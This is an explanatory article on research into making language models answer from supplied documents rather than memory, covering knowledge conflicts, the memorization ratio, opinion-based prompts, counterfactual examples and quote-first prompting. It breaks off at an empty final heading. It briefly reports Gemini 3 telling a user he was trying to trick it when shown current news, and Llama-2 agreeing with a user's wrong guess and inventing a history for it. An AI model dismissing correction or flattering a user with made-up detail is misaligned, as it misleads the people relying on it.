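# Prompting language models to follow supplied documents: what it achieves and where it falls short

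## What it means for a model to follow a document

A large language model learns facts from its training text that it can later state without a document to read. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People often want the model to answer only from a particular text instead. They paste a contract or a set of notes into the prompt, or use a search system that finds passages and adds them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Text added to the prompt in either way is a supplied document.

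The supplied document and the model's parametric knowledge can give different answers, which is called a knowledge conflict. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short passage that describes Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter. A GPT-3.5 model, with training data from before the last quarter of 2021, was given this passage and asked who the CEO of Twitter was. It answered Jack Dorsey.

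Newer models run into this conflict too. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describes a test that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it kept answering that the year was 2024, even after Karpathy supplied news articles, images and search screenshots. It replied that he was trying to trick it. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such conflicts happen, but this one arose without a researcher altering a text to produce it.

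There are several reasons to want a model to follow a supplied document over its own memory. People usually supply documents because a model's memory has gaps and goes out of date, and retraining the model to fix this is expensive, as Augenstein (2025) explains in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Some documents are also private. A firm's internal security policy is unlikely to have been in any model's training data, so what a model recalls about security policies in general is irrelevant. In summarizing and in extraction (pulling names, dates or relations out of a text to fill a database), the user wants to know what this text contains. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), a paper on hospital discharge summaries, holds that new information with no support in the doctors' notes makes a summary less transparent even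 when the information is true. Lawyers also need a model to say when the file does not contain the answer, so *Thomson* (2026), on the continued training of frontier models, includes a test of this.

The easiest way to get any of this behaviour is to ask for it in the prompt, which anyone can do with any model. Training the model further, or changing the procedure that selects its words, takes access and skill that most users lack. So the practical question is how much of this behaviour a prompt alone can produce.

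### Answering and abstaining

Context-faithfulness means answering according to the supplied document, whether or not it is true, and declining to answer when the document doesn't support an answer. The Twitter passage tests the first requirement. To test the second, called abstention, Zhou and colleagues use a passage that states only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, Washington, and ask whether he is the founder of Microsoft. The faithful reply is "I don't know". GPT-3.5 replied "yes", which is true but not supported by the passage.

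A model that follows a document should answer from it when it contains the answer and abstain when it doesn't. A model could meet the first demand by always answering, or the second by always abstaining, so *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests both together. For each question, it pairs a passage that contains the answer with one that differs only in lacking the key information. A faithful model answers correctly from the first passage and abstains on the second. Answering without support is called over-answering, and abstaining despite support is called over-abstention.

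They tested 39 open models of up to 70 billion parameters this way, telling each one to answer only from the passage or else reply "I don't know". The great majority erred more often by answering when the passage lacked the answer than by abstaining when it contained one. The best model got both halves right on 64 percent of the pairs. Every model also sometimes gave the true answer when the passage no longer contained it, most likely from parametric knowledge. The test did not include the largest commercial models, so the figures do not describe the best systems of 2026. They do show that models can often fail to follow a passage even when explicitly told to.

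### Truth, hallucination and honest reasoning

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with truth. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage which states that water has a smell. A model that reads it and writes "water is odorless" has written something true and unfaithful. The opposite happens as well, and the Twitter passage has become an example of it. Twitter is now X, and Hutchinson (2026), in *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*, reports that X now belongs to a combined company with SpaceX and xAI. A model that reads the old passage today and reports Musk as the CEO of Twitter is still perfectly faithful. It has followed a document that is out of date. (Documents that are false, by accident or by design, make this a practical danger.)

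Evaluators who care about both correctness and faithfulness have to score them separately, because a response can have one without the other. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering inside a company, counts a response as correct if it contains the expected answer and as faithful if the evidence available to the model supports its claims.

Some researchers use "hallucination" for text that is false about the world, and others use it for text that departs from its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the second sense and treats faithfulness as the antonym. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) includes a passage altered to state that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that answers "Taiwan" when given this passage hallucinates only in the first sense, while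 a model that answers "Germany" hallucinates only in the second. Unless a writer specifies the sense, a claim that some prompt "reduces hallucination" could mean either.

The choice of definition also changes how models rank. Bao and colleagues had people label summaries by ten models, choosing cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. Additions that a reader would accept or welcome got a separate label, "benign". When only unwanted additions counted as errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, came fourth, with errors in 49 percent of its summaries. A strict definition of faithfulness also counts the benign and doubtful additions, which raised the figure to 84 percent and put the model in a tie for seventh.

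Faithfulness is hardest to separate from whether the model gives an honest account of its own answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with a document stating that it is Berlin. A model might take the answer from the document and cite it. It might also produce "Berlin" from memory, look for a document that agrees, and cite that. They call the second process post-rationalization, and its output is identical to that of the first.

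Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a way to detect some of these cases. A 7-billion-parameter model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for about one cited claim in seven on two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for one in eleven on the third.

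*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) names the two properties separately. It uses "process faithfulness" for a match between the reasoning a model writes out and the way it actually reached its answer, and "context faithfulness" for support in the source for each step of that reasoning. People checked the reasoning step by step, on examples chosen because automatic judges disagreed about them. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 percent still ended in the right answer, so scoring answers alone would have missed them.

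Zhou and colleagues say that a faithful model should "genuinely" draw on the text, but they measure only its answers. Nearly all the evidence on prompting also comes from measuring answers, so context-faithfulness is best treated as a property of the output. An answer can be faithful in this sense even if the model didn't draw on the text to produce it.

### Swapping the answer

The Berlin example also shows why ordinary questions make poor tests. When the document and the model's memory agree, you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Researchers therefore use counterfactual documents, which they write or edit to state a false answer, and check which answer the model gives.

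The standard way to test whether a model follows a document is entity substitution, for which Longpre and colleagues built an automated procedure. Given a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, the software checks that the answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. It then draws another answer of the same type from the same collection of questions and replaces every mention of the original in the passage. "The United States declared war on Germany" becomes "The United States declared war on Taiwan", and the right answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" becomes Taiwan. One of their models still answered Germany when given the altered passage.

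The replacement answer has to be the same type as the original, because putting a date in place of a person usually produces nonsense. Human graders found 84 percent of same-type swaps grammatical, but only 16 percent of cross-type swaps. When asked to mark the words that answered the question, graders marked the new answer 82 percent of the time in passages with same-type swaps, and the original answer 91 percent of the time in unaltered passages. Some of a model's apparent failures to follow the document are therefore caused by flaws in the altered passage, and a score of 100 percent is not a realistic target.

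Swapping the answer in a document creates a knowledge conflict only if the model can give the original answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues therefore first ask the model each question without a document, to get its closed-book answer, and keep only the questions it answers correctly. This left 2,773 questions for their largest model. Longpre and colleagues had used a looser filter, keeping questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. A model can do this by reading the passage, even if it has no memory of the fact.

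Filtering the questions can reverse a finding. On the filtered questions, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models were generally less likely to repeat their memorized answers. On the full set, larger models relied on memory more because they had memorized more answers. Comparing two results on this subject therefore requires first checking how the questions were filtered.

### The memorization ratio

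Longpre and colleagues sort the answers to altered passages into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. Write p_o for the share of original answers and p_s for the share of substitutes. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

It gives, among the answers that match either source, the share that match memory. A fully faithful model scores 0, and a model that ignores every document scores 1, or 100 percent. Counts work as well as shares. The following are invented, for two prompts that someone has tried on the same 200 altered passages:

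| | Original answer | Substitute answer | Neither | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60 | 120 | 20 | 60/180 = 33% |
| Prompt B | 5 | 45 | 150 | 5/50 = 10% |

Prompt B has a far better ratio, but the model gave the document's answer 45 times out of 200 under prompt B, compared with 120 times under prompt A. The ratio excludes the 150 answers that match neither source.

Real results are seldom so extreme, but the effect does occur. Longpre and colleagues tested an extractive model, which can only answer by copying a stretch of the passage. Its memorization ratio was close to zero, as expected. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it gave an answer matching neither source at least 15 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time on news articles unlike its training data. The ratio is a fairer guide to Zhou and colleagues' results. With GPT-3.5 and no worked examples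 in the prompt, their best rewording lowered the ratio from 35.2 to 9.1 percent and raised the share of answers matching the document from 59.0 to 79.1 percent. Answers matching neither source also rose, from about 8.9 to 13.0 percent, so the improvement was somewhat smaller than the ratio alone suggests.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from that remainder, all from models that write freely. In 19 of them, the model named something found nowhere in the passage. For example, one altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" (the original had "The Crazy Chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". Another seven were stray pieces of the passage. But 13 were either variants of one of the two expected answers or different answers that were also correct, and they were counted in the remainder only because the scoring required an exact match.

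The formula also leaves out abstentions, so a model could lower its ratio by replying "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have answered from memory. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a separate "unknown ratio" for this reply. A single response can also contain both answers, for instance when a model names Musk and adds that Dorsey held the post before. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) avoids this by making each question a multiple choice between the memory answer, the document's answer and "Uncertain". This makes scoring unambiguous, but the task looks less like ordinary use. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio is ambiguous when the model may never have known the original answer, because the model may be following the document or may simply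 have had no competing answer in memory.

A reader should want the raw shares p_o and p_s, then, along with the ratio and a separate figure for abstention.

Swapped passages may differ from the documents people really supply. Augenstein reports that text retrieved by a search system rarely flatly contradicts a model's memory, and that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject what they are given. A recent experiment outside question answering is consistent with this. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models write short texts in four languages from lists of facts, some true and some false. They expected the false lists to produce clearly less faithful texts, but the difference was only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also found that using a poorly chosen model as the judge would have made the conflict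 look stronger than it was.

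## Rewording the question and showing counterfactual examples

Much of the later work on making models follow documents starts from two prompting techniques that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. One rewords the question to be about what a speaker said. The other puts worked examples containing false facts before the real question.

The main test model was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. It is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The experiments are still worth knowing in detail because researchers still use the same prompts as a baseline, and because the comparisons between prompts give clues about why wording affects faithfulness.

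### Five prompts for one question

A one-sentence version of the altered World War 1 passage from Longpre and colleagues shows how the prompts differ. The answer faithful to the passage is "Taiwan" for every prompt.

| Prompt | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Base | The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Who did US fight in world war 1? |
| Attributed | The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Who did US fight in world war 1 based on the given text? |
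| Instructed | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Who did US fight in world war 1? |
| Opinion-based | Bob said "The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917." Who did US fight in world war 1 in Bob's opinion? |
| Opinion plus instruction | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. Bob said "The United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917." Who did US fight in world war 1 in Bob's opinion? |

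In the real prompts, "Q:" and "A:" also mark the question and the place for the answer.

Zhou and colleagues found the instruction through automatic prompt search, in which a language model reads sample inputs and outputs and proposes instructions that could connect them, and software keeps the instruction that works best. The selected instruction directs the model to the passage but includes no rule for which source to follow if the passage contradicts the model's memory. None of the five prompts states such a rule outright.

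An instruction to answer only from the passage would have been a stronger baseline for the opinion-based prompt. More recent models mostly follow such an instruction. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight of them did so 95 to 99 percent of the time.

The opinion-based prompt presents the whole passage as a quotation from Bob, and to make it fit, the released code deletes every double quotation mark in the passage. This does little harm to an encyclopedia paragraph. But it would remove information from a contract, where quotation marks often show which terms have a special definition, or from an interview, where they separate one speaker from another.

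### How much the wording helped

The main test used the 2,773 filtered questions described earlier, all from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages. With no worked examples in the prompt, the base prompt gave a memorization ratio of 35.2 percent. The instructed prompt lowered it to about 18 percent and the attributed prompt to about 17 percent. The opinion-based prompt lowered it to 11 percent, and the prompt combining opinion and instruction lowered it to 9.1 percent.

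The combined prompt therefore has the best ratio, but its advantage over the opinion-based prompt alone is doubtful. Both produced the passage's answer about 79 percent of the time. The ratio improved because adding the instruction replaced about two percentage points of remembered answers with answers that matched neither source.

The scoring was also lenient. The released code ignores case, punctuation and articles, and checks whether an expected answer appears anywhere in the reply. A reply such as "Bob says Taiwan, but it was Germany" would therefore count both as following the passage and as answering from memory. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later used a stricter rule, under which a reply doesn't count as following the passage if it also contains the original answer or denies the new one. This makes little difference for models that reply in a word or two, but matters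 more for chat models because they tend to add a correction.

### Why asking for Bob's opinion might help

Zhou and colleagues argue by analogy with how people answer questions. People can answer "Who did the United States fight in World War 1?" from memory, because the answer doesn't depend on who is talking. To answer "Who does Bob think the United States fought?", they have to pay attention to Bob, since opinions differ. A model has likewise learned many facts about the war but nothing about this Bob, so the second question should make it rely on the passage.

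The results fit this account, but they also fit several others, because the experiment measured only answers.

The attributed prompt is the best check available within the experiment, because it refers to the text without using a narrator or asking for an opinion. It cut the ratio from 35.2 to about 17 percent, while the opinion-based prompt cut it to 11. Roughly three quarters of the improvement therefore appears when the question merely mentions the text, and Bob, the narrator, could account for the remaining quarter. The two prompts also differ in small ways that may not have mattered, though language models can react to such differences. In the released code, the attributed question for this test ends with a typing error ("based on the given tex?"), and only the opinion-based prompts have a space after "Q:".

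A second difficulty is that the opinion-based prompt both turns the passage into a quotation and changes the question. Some evidence suggests that the quotation alone works against faithfulness. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was, then gave them one more piece of information and asked again. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less certain. Jhang introduced the new information either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the "Someone said that" wording moved the model's estimate 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less than the other wording did.

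So models tend to discount hearsay, as people do. If they also discount what Bob says, the benefit of the opinion-based prompt must come from the question, which asks what Bob thinks, so his reliability doesn't matter. The two experiments differ too much to settle this, because Jhang's models were judging whether something was true, and models may discount a claim from an anonymous "someone" more than one from a named person.

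In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) varied the frame and the question separately, though with labels instead of a narrator. They placed a false statement of the answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 chose the false answer 80.2 percent of the time when the statement was labelled "Reference:" and 11.4 percent when it was labelled "Example:". When the final request told the model to choose "based on the reference above", these figures rose to 99.6 and 26.8 percent. Both the label and the request therefore affected the answers, but a request to use the text did not make up for a label that suggested it was only an illustration. An equivalent test of the opinion-based prompt would need a quotation followed by an ordinary question, and an unquoted passage followed by a question about its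 writer's opinion, but the five prompts include neither.

Another possible explanation is that Bob is a third party. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), models had to confirm that a person held a false belief. They were right about 80.7 percent of the time when James or Mary held the belief, but only 54.4 percent when the user did, because they tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. If the same tendency applies here, a prompt that begins "Bob said" should do better than one that begins "I believe", even though both ask about an opinion.

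The opinion-based prompt may also help because its quotation marks show where the passage begins and ends. Fu (2025), in *SI-FACT*, found that on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 this prompt did no better than labelling the two parts "Context:" and "Question:". Adding a narrator may still help on other models, but the experiments so far better support the broader claim that models follow a passage more often when the prompt makes clear that the question is about the passage.

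### Worked examples with false facts

People often improve a model's answers by showing it a few solved examples before the real question. Zhou and colleagues found that in a knowledge conflict, this can make the model less likely to follow the passage. With the base prompt, adding examples that contained true facts raised GPT-3.5's memorization ratio from 35.2 to 53.3 percent, meaning it gave its remembered answer more often than the passage's.

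This is probably because a true example is ambiguous in the same way as the Berlin question. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France and the example gives "Paris" as the answer, that answer could come from the passage or from memory. Even many such examples fit the rule "answer from memory" as well as they fit "answer from the passage", and a model that adopts the first rule will ignore the altered passage.

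In a counterfactual demonstration, the passage might state that Lyon is the capital of France, and the example gives "Lyon" as the answer. That answer can only come from the passage, which removes the ambiguity about which source to use. The examples contain no explicit rule about which source to prefer, but the answer in each one follows the passage.

The effect was large, as the memorization ratios for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions show:

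| Worked examples | Base prompt | Opinion plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| Factual | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| Counterfactual | 7.0% | 3.0% |

Counterfactual examples with the base prompt did slightly better than the best rewording without examples. Combining the examples with that rewording gave the lowest ratio, and about 91 percent of replies contained the passage's answer. Because some altered passages are flawed, these results are probably close to the best possible on such a test.

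The middle row also suggests that adding a few true examples to a carefully worded prompt, perhaps only to show the model what format to use, could undo much of what the wording achieved.

Zhou and colleagues chose the examples separately for each test question. They converted the question and every available example into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and picked the examples whose vectors pointed in the direction most similar to the question's, so a question about a war would tend to come with examples about other wars. The released code uses up to 16 examples and drops some if the prompt would exceed the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also words the examples the same way as the test question, so under the opinion-based prompt Bob is the speaker in every example.

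Choosing similar examples may not be necessary. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) had already used counterfactual examples, and picked its 16 at random. It kept the 21,188 questions from Natural Questions that a GPT-3 model could answer from memory, and supplied an altered passage with each. The model gave the passage's answer 85.4 percent of the time and its memorized answer 4.5 percent of the time, a memorization ratio of 5 percent. This is in the same range as Zhou and colleagues' result with the base prompt, although the models and the selection of questions were different.

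The earlier experiment compared GPT-3 only with a smaller model trained for the task, so it could not show how much it mattered that the examples were false. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing one model's results with true examples and with false ones. The earlier experiment did show, however, that false examples do not always make a model follow the passage. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters saw the same kind of examples and gave the passage's answer only 40 percent of the time. Most of its other answers matched neither the passage nor what the model had memorized, which suggests that it was having trouble reading the passage more than relying on memory.

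Counterfactual examples also take more work than rewording the question. A researcher with thousands of labelled questions can produce them automatically by swapping names, but a lawyer with a single contract would have to write them by hand and make sure their false facts could not end up in an answer about the contract. Rewording alone brought most of the improvement, so it was the better choice for most users of GPT-3.5.

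### A second task, a second model and unaltered passages

Natural Questions consists of short factual questions, which a model may be able to answer from its training. Zhou and colleagues also tested relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people or organizations in a sentence are related. To create a conflict, they paired names with a sentence expressing a different relation from the one the model had learned in training. For instance, a sentence could present Bill Gates as an ordinary employee of Microsoft, when the model had learned that he founded it.

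Prompting helped less in relation extraction than in question answering. The memorization ratio was 22.5 percent with the base prompt and 11.6 percent with the best combination of wording and counterfactual examples. The base prompt's ratio was lower than in question answering, perhaps because naming the relation in a sentence requires reading the sentence, so even the base prompt directs the model to the text. But with the best prompts, the model still relied on memory more than it did in question answering. A ratio measured on trivia questions is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much a model will rely on memory when it extracts relations from documents to fill a database.

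The two techniques also made Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller open model from Meta, more faithful. In a later test on a new set of altered passages, Bi and colleagues found that opinion plus instruction halved this model's ratio, from 29.4 to 14.7 percent, though the same prompts had mixed results on newer models.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their prompts on the original passages, since a prompt that makes a model follow false passages would be of little use if it made the model worse at reading true ones. They found that the prompts improved faithfulness without lowering accuracy on the original passages. This suggests that the odd phrasing did not confuse the model, but the test is easy to pass because a model can answer these questions correctly from memory.

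### When the passage has no answer

In principle, the opinion-based wording should also help a model abstain. If a passage mentions only where Bill Gates was born, the model can still use its training data to answer who founded Microsoft, but not who Bob thinks founded it.

Zhou and colleagues tested abstention on 113 questions from RealTime QA, a collection of multiple-choice news quizzes. The questions concerned events too recent for GPT-3.5 to have learned about in training, and came with articles found by a search engine. For 50 of them, the articles did not contain the answer, so the correct option was "I don't know".

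With the base prompt and no worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 30.6 percent of the unanswerable questions right. With the opinion-plus-instruction prompt, it got 87.8 percent right. These are 15 and 43 questions out of 49. One of the 50 was probably left out because its prompt was too long; the released code skips such cases. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even in so small a test.

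The smaller differences between prompts deserve more caution. The attributed prompt reached about 65 percent, the instructed prompt about 82 percent and the opinion-based prompt about 83 percent. The scores of the instructed and combined prompts differ by only three questions.

The instructed prompt's success is also rather strange. Its instruction for this test, again found by automatic search, was "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs". The run without worked examples had no such pairs, yet the prompt did about as well there as the one using Bob. Perhaps the word "provided" was enough to direct the model to the articles, or perhaps any instruction made it more careful. Either way, the result is evidence against attributing the whole improvement to the narrator.

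The format made abstaining easier than it would be in ordinary use, because "I don't know" was one of the options given to GPT-3.5. The model did not have to write an answer, since the released code calculates the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one. A chat model answering an open question has no such list and may produce a plausible answer instead of abstaining. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) tested GPT-4o on open questions about Singapore government policies, with the relevant facts removed from the supplied material. GPT-4o abstained on 38 percent of questions with an opinion-based prompt and 61 percent with a strict instruction to rely only on that material.

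Among the other models Zhou and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B-chat recognized unanswerable questions better with the new wording but got fewer of the answerable ones right. A model that becomes more reluctant to answer in general will show the same pattern. For a user who mostly asks questions that the document does answer, the change could do more harm than good.

Smaller models in the GPT-3 family did not benefit from the rewording. This makes sense if the prompt works by directing the model's attention to the passage. To abstain correctly, the model must still detect that the passage lacks the answer, and a prompt can't give it that ability.

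### Reliable documents and single-step questions

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the supplied document is reliable and counted it as a success whenever the model repeated a falsehood from an altered passage. In real use, the same behaviour would pass on errors in the document. Counterfactual examples are riskier in this respect than rewording the question, because each one shows the model accepting a statement that it could have recognized as false.

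They also did not test questions that take several steps, such as this one from Bi and colleagues: "Who is the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship?" Moore was an English footballer, so a model answering from memory will take the country to be the United Kingdom. If the supplied text makes Moore an American, the model has to carry that change into the second step, where its memory of the United Kingdom's head of state may still interfere. When Bi and colleagues put questions of this kind to Llama-2-7B-chat with the opinion-plus-instruction prompt, the memorization ratio was 23.5 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for one-step questions.

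## Prompts that make the model quote, restate or compare before answering

Some prompts make the model write something before its final answer, such as a quotation, notes on each passage, a cleaned-up copy of the input, or its own answer for comparison. These prompts target different failures. A model can overlook the one sentence that matters in a long document, get distracted by irrelevant text, or find the right sentence and still answer from memory. A prompt that helps with one failure may not help with the others.

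### Quoting before answering

Asking for quotations first is mainly a remedy for overlooked sentences. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a current guide for users of its Claude models, recommends it for documents longer than 20,000 tokens. In the guide's example, Claude reviews a privacy policy by first copying out the relevant passages, or stating that it found none, and then basing its analysis only on what it copied. For a question about a contract, the prompt might read:

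> Copy out, word for word, every sentence in the contract about early termination. If there are none, write "No relevant quotes found". Then answer my question using only those sentences.

Quoting first puts the relevant sentences next to the answer, when they might otherwise be thousands of words away. Anthropic gives no measurements of how well this works. An older version of the guide, *Minimizing hallucinations*, warned that it worked less well on documents under 300 words, where Claude was more likely to invent quotations.

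The most direct test found that asking for evidence before the answer made almost no difference. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions along with facts from Wikidata, an open database. The usual prompt asked for the answer first and then the supporting facts, and a second prompt reversed the order. Over 1,500 trials, putting the evidence first raised the evidence-faithfulness score by 0.028 and lowered answer accuracy by 0.021, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered accuracy slightly. But each prompt contained only about 50 short database entries, so the test didn't cover long documents, where a model might overlook a sentence.

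Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested 13 models on texts of up to a million characters, with numbered lines. One question asks which character in a book cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. The book never says so directly, but line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. The model must give the line number and then the name. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that citing lines acts as a "reasoning scaffold", helping models work out the answer. Their citation prompt also told the model to use only the text and to reply "NA" if the answer wasn't there, which may account for some of the benefit, because the prompt without citations did neither. Still, the result gives some support to Anthropic's advice for long documents.

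A prompt should say explicitly that quotations must be exact. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models for concerns in the parent's own words, without demanding exact wording. On ten transcripts, 95.0 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations were word for word, but only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's were. Software can catch inexact quotations by searching the document for them. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows that software can also prevent nearly all inexact quotations by restricting which words the model may produce, though a prompt alone can't do this.

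### "According to Wikipedia"

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, also prompted models to quote, but from their training data. They added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and supplied no document. They then measured the share of 25-character sequences in each response that also appeared in Wikipedia. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, the Wikipedia phrase raised this share from 32.8 to 34.3 percent and the share of correct answers from 32.9 to 34.8 percent. Across the other models they tested, their best phrase produced relative improvements of 5 to 105 percent.

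Such a phrase could backfire in a knowledge conflict. Suppose a user pastes in a newly revised Wikipedia article and asks what is true "according to Wikipedia". A model that recites the old version from memory has arguably done what the user asked. The phrase "according to the article below" avoids this ambiguity.

### Taking notes on each passage

A search system often returns several passages, of which only some are useful. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, wrote a prompt to keep the useless ones from misleading the model. It gives the model five steps:

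1. Read the question and five Wikipedia passages.
2. Write notes on the main points of the passages.
3. Discuss how relevant the passages are to the question.
4. If any are relevant, answer briefly from them.
5. If none are, answer without them.

In one example, the question is when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. A system that answered directly gave 2016, because one passage described Chicago's bid for that year's games. The system that took notes recorded that the passage didn't include the bid's outcome, found 1996 in another passage, and gave that as its answer.

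Prompting GPT-4 to write notes before answering improved its accuracy only slightly. Its average across three sets of questions was 63.1 percent with a plain prompt, 64.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 65.7 percent with notes. With no passages at all, it scored 61.5 percent. Training Llama-2-7B to write notes brought larger improvements. When every passage was irrelevant, the trained model scored 47.7 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for the same model trained to answer directly. Writing the notes also increased the average time per question from 0.6 to 12 seconds. Both GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B are now several generations old.

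Step 5 is wrong for anyone who wants answers only from the passages, because it tells the model to answer from memory when it should abstain. Yu and colleagues wanted correct answers from any source, so their accuracy scores include correct answers from memory. Changing the step to "If none are, say that the passages do not contain the answer" would suit context-faithfulness better, but they didn't test a prompt like this on GPT-4.

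### Removing distracting text

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the model delete distracting text before answering. They first prompt the model to extract the unbiased part of the user's text, leaving out the user's opinions, and to restate the question. Then, in a separate prompt, they give the model only this rewritten version and ask for an answer.

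For example, a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar, and hesitantly suggested Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B-chat agreed and made up a history of Depp's time in the band. When it rewrote the input before answering, it dropped the user's guess and correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

On 200 trivia questions with added opinions, some right and some wrong, rewriting the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 62.8 to 80.3 percent. Accuracy was 82.0 percent when the researchers, rather than the model, removed the opinions. Adding "Answer in an unbiased way" to the original prompt raised accuracy from 62.8 to 71.7 percent. When the second prompt included both the original text and the rewritten version, accuracy was 74.5 percent, so the opinions still influenced the model.

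A variant of the prompt asks the model to keep only text related to the question. One maths problem about how much candy Mary has includes an irrelevant sentence saying that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The model used this in its calculation and answered 328 instead of 25. On problems with distracting sentences like this, rewriting the problems this way raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent.

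These experiments did not test knowledge conflicts. The Dogstar example is nearly the opposite case, because the model's memory was right and the text in the prompt was wrong, so deleting the text left the model to answer from memory. If a document contradicts what the model remembers, the same method could delete the sentence the user wants it to follow. The method would work especially badly with the opinion-based prompt, which presents the entire document as Bob's opinion.

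### Comparing the document with memory

Some prompts make the model state its own answer from memory and compare it with the document's. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They had the model write a short text about each of about 9,000 topics, then swapped names or terms to create versions that contradicted the originals.

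Their prompt includes a worked example with a passage that calls acetone the simplest amide (a type of chemical compound) derived from acetic acid. The correct answer is acetamide. The prompt tells the model to:

1. ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge ("acetamide");
2. find any sentences in the passage that answer the question;
3. extract the answer from them ("acetone");
4. decide whether the two answers conflict.

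The model found only 43 percent of the conflicts this way. Its F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts it found with the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.535 out of 1. It scored much lower, 0.242, when asked directly whether there was a conflict. It scored higher, 0.621, with self-ask, a general method in which the model poses and answers its own follow-up questions. In this test, the model also compared the two answers when using self-ask, but it gave the document's answer first.

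Wang and colleagues argue that the user, not the model, should choose between the answers, so another of their prompts asks for one answer based only on the document and another based only on the model's knowledge. GPT-3.5 gave both correctly 56.9 percent of the time with this prompt, compared with 3.1 percent when they asked for both without an example. Having both answers is useful to someone who wants to know about a disagreement, but not to software that needs a single answer from the document.

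To get a single answer when the document and the model's own knowledge disagree, a prompt needs a rule for which takes priority. A prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) has the model answer from its own knowledge, check whether the document agrees, and keep its own answer if it doesn't. To make a model follow the document, a user would have to reverse that priority.

The comparison also fails if the model's "own" answer comes from the document. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a definition of Pareto optimality (where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) with the term changed to "trade balance", and asked it to check the text against its knowledge. In four of five attempts, it repeated the false definition as its own knowledge and reported no conflict. Asking the question in a separate conversation without the document, as researchers do to get a closed-book answer,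 would prevent this.

### What developers currently advise

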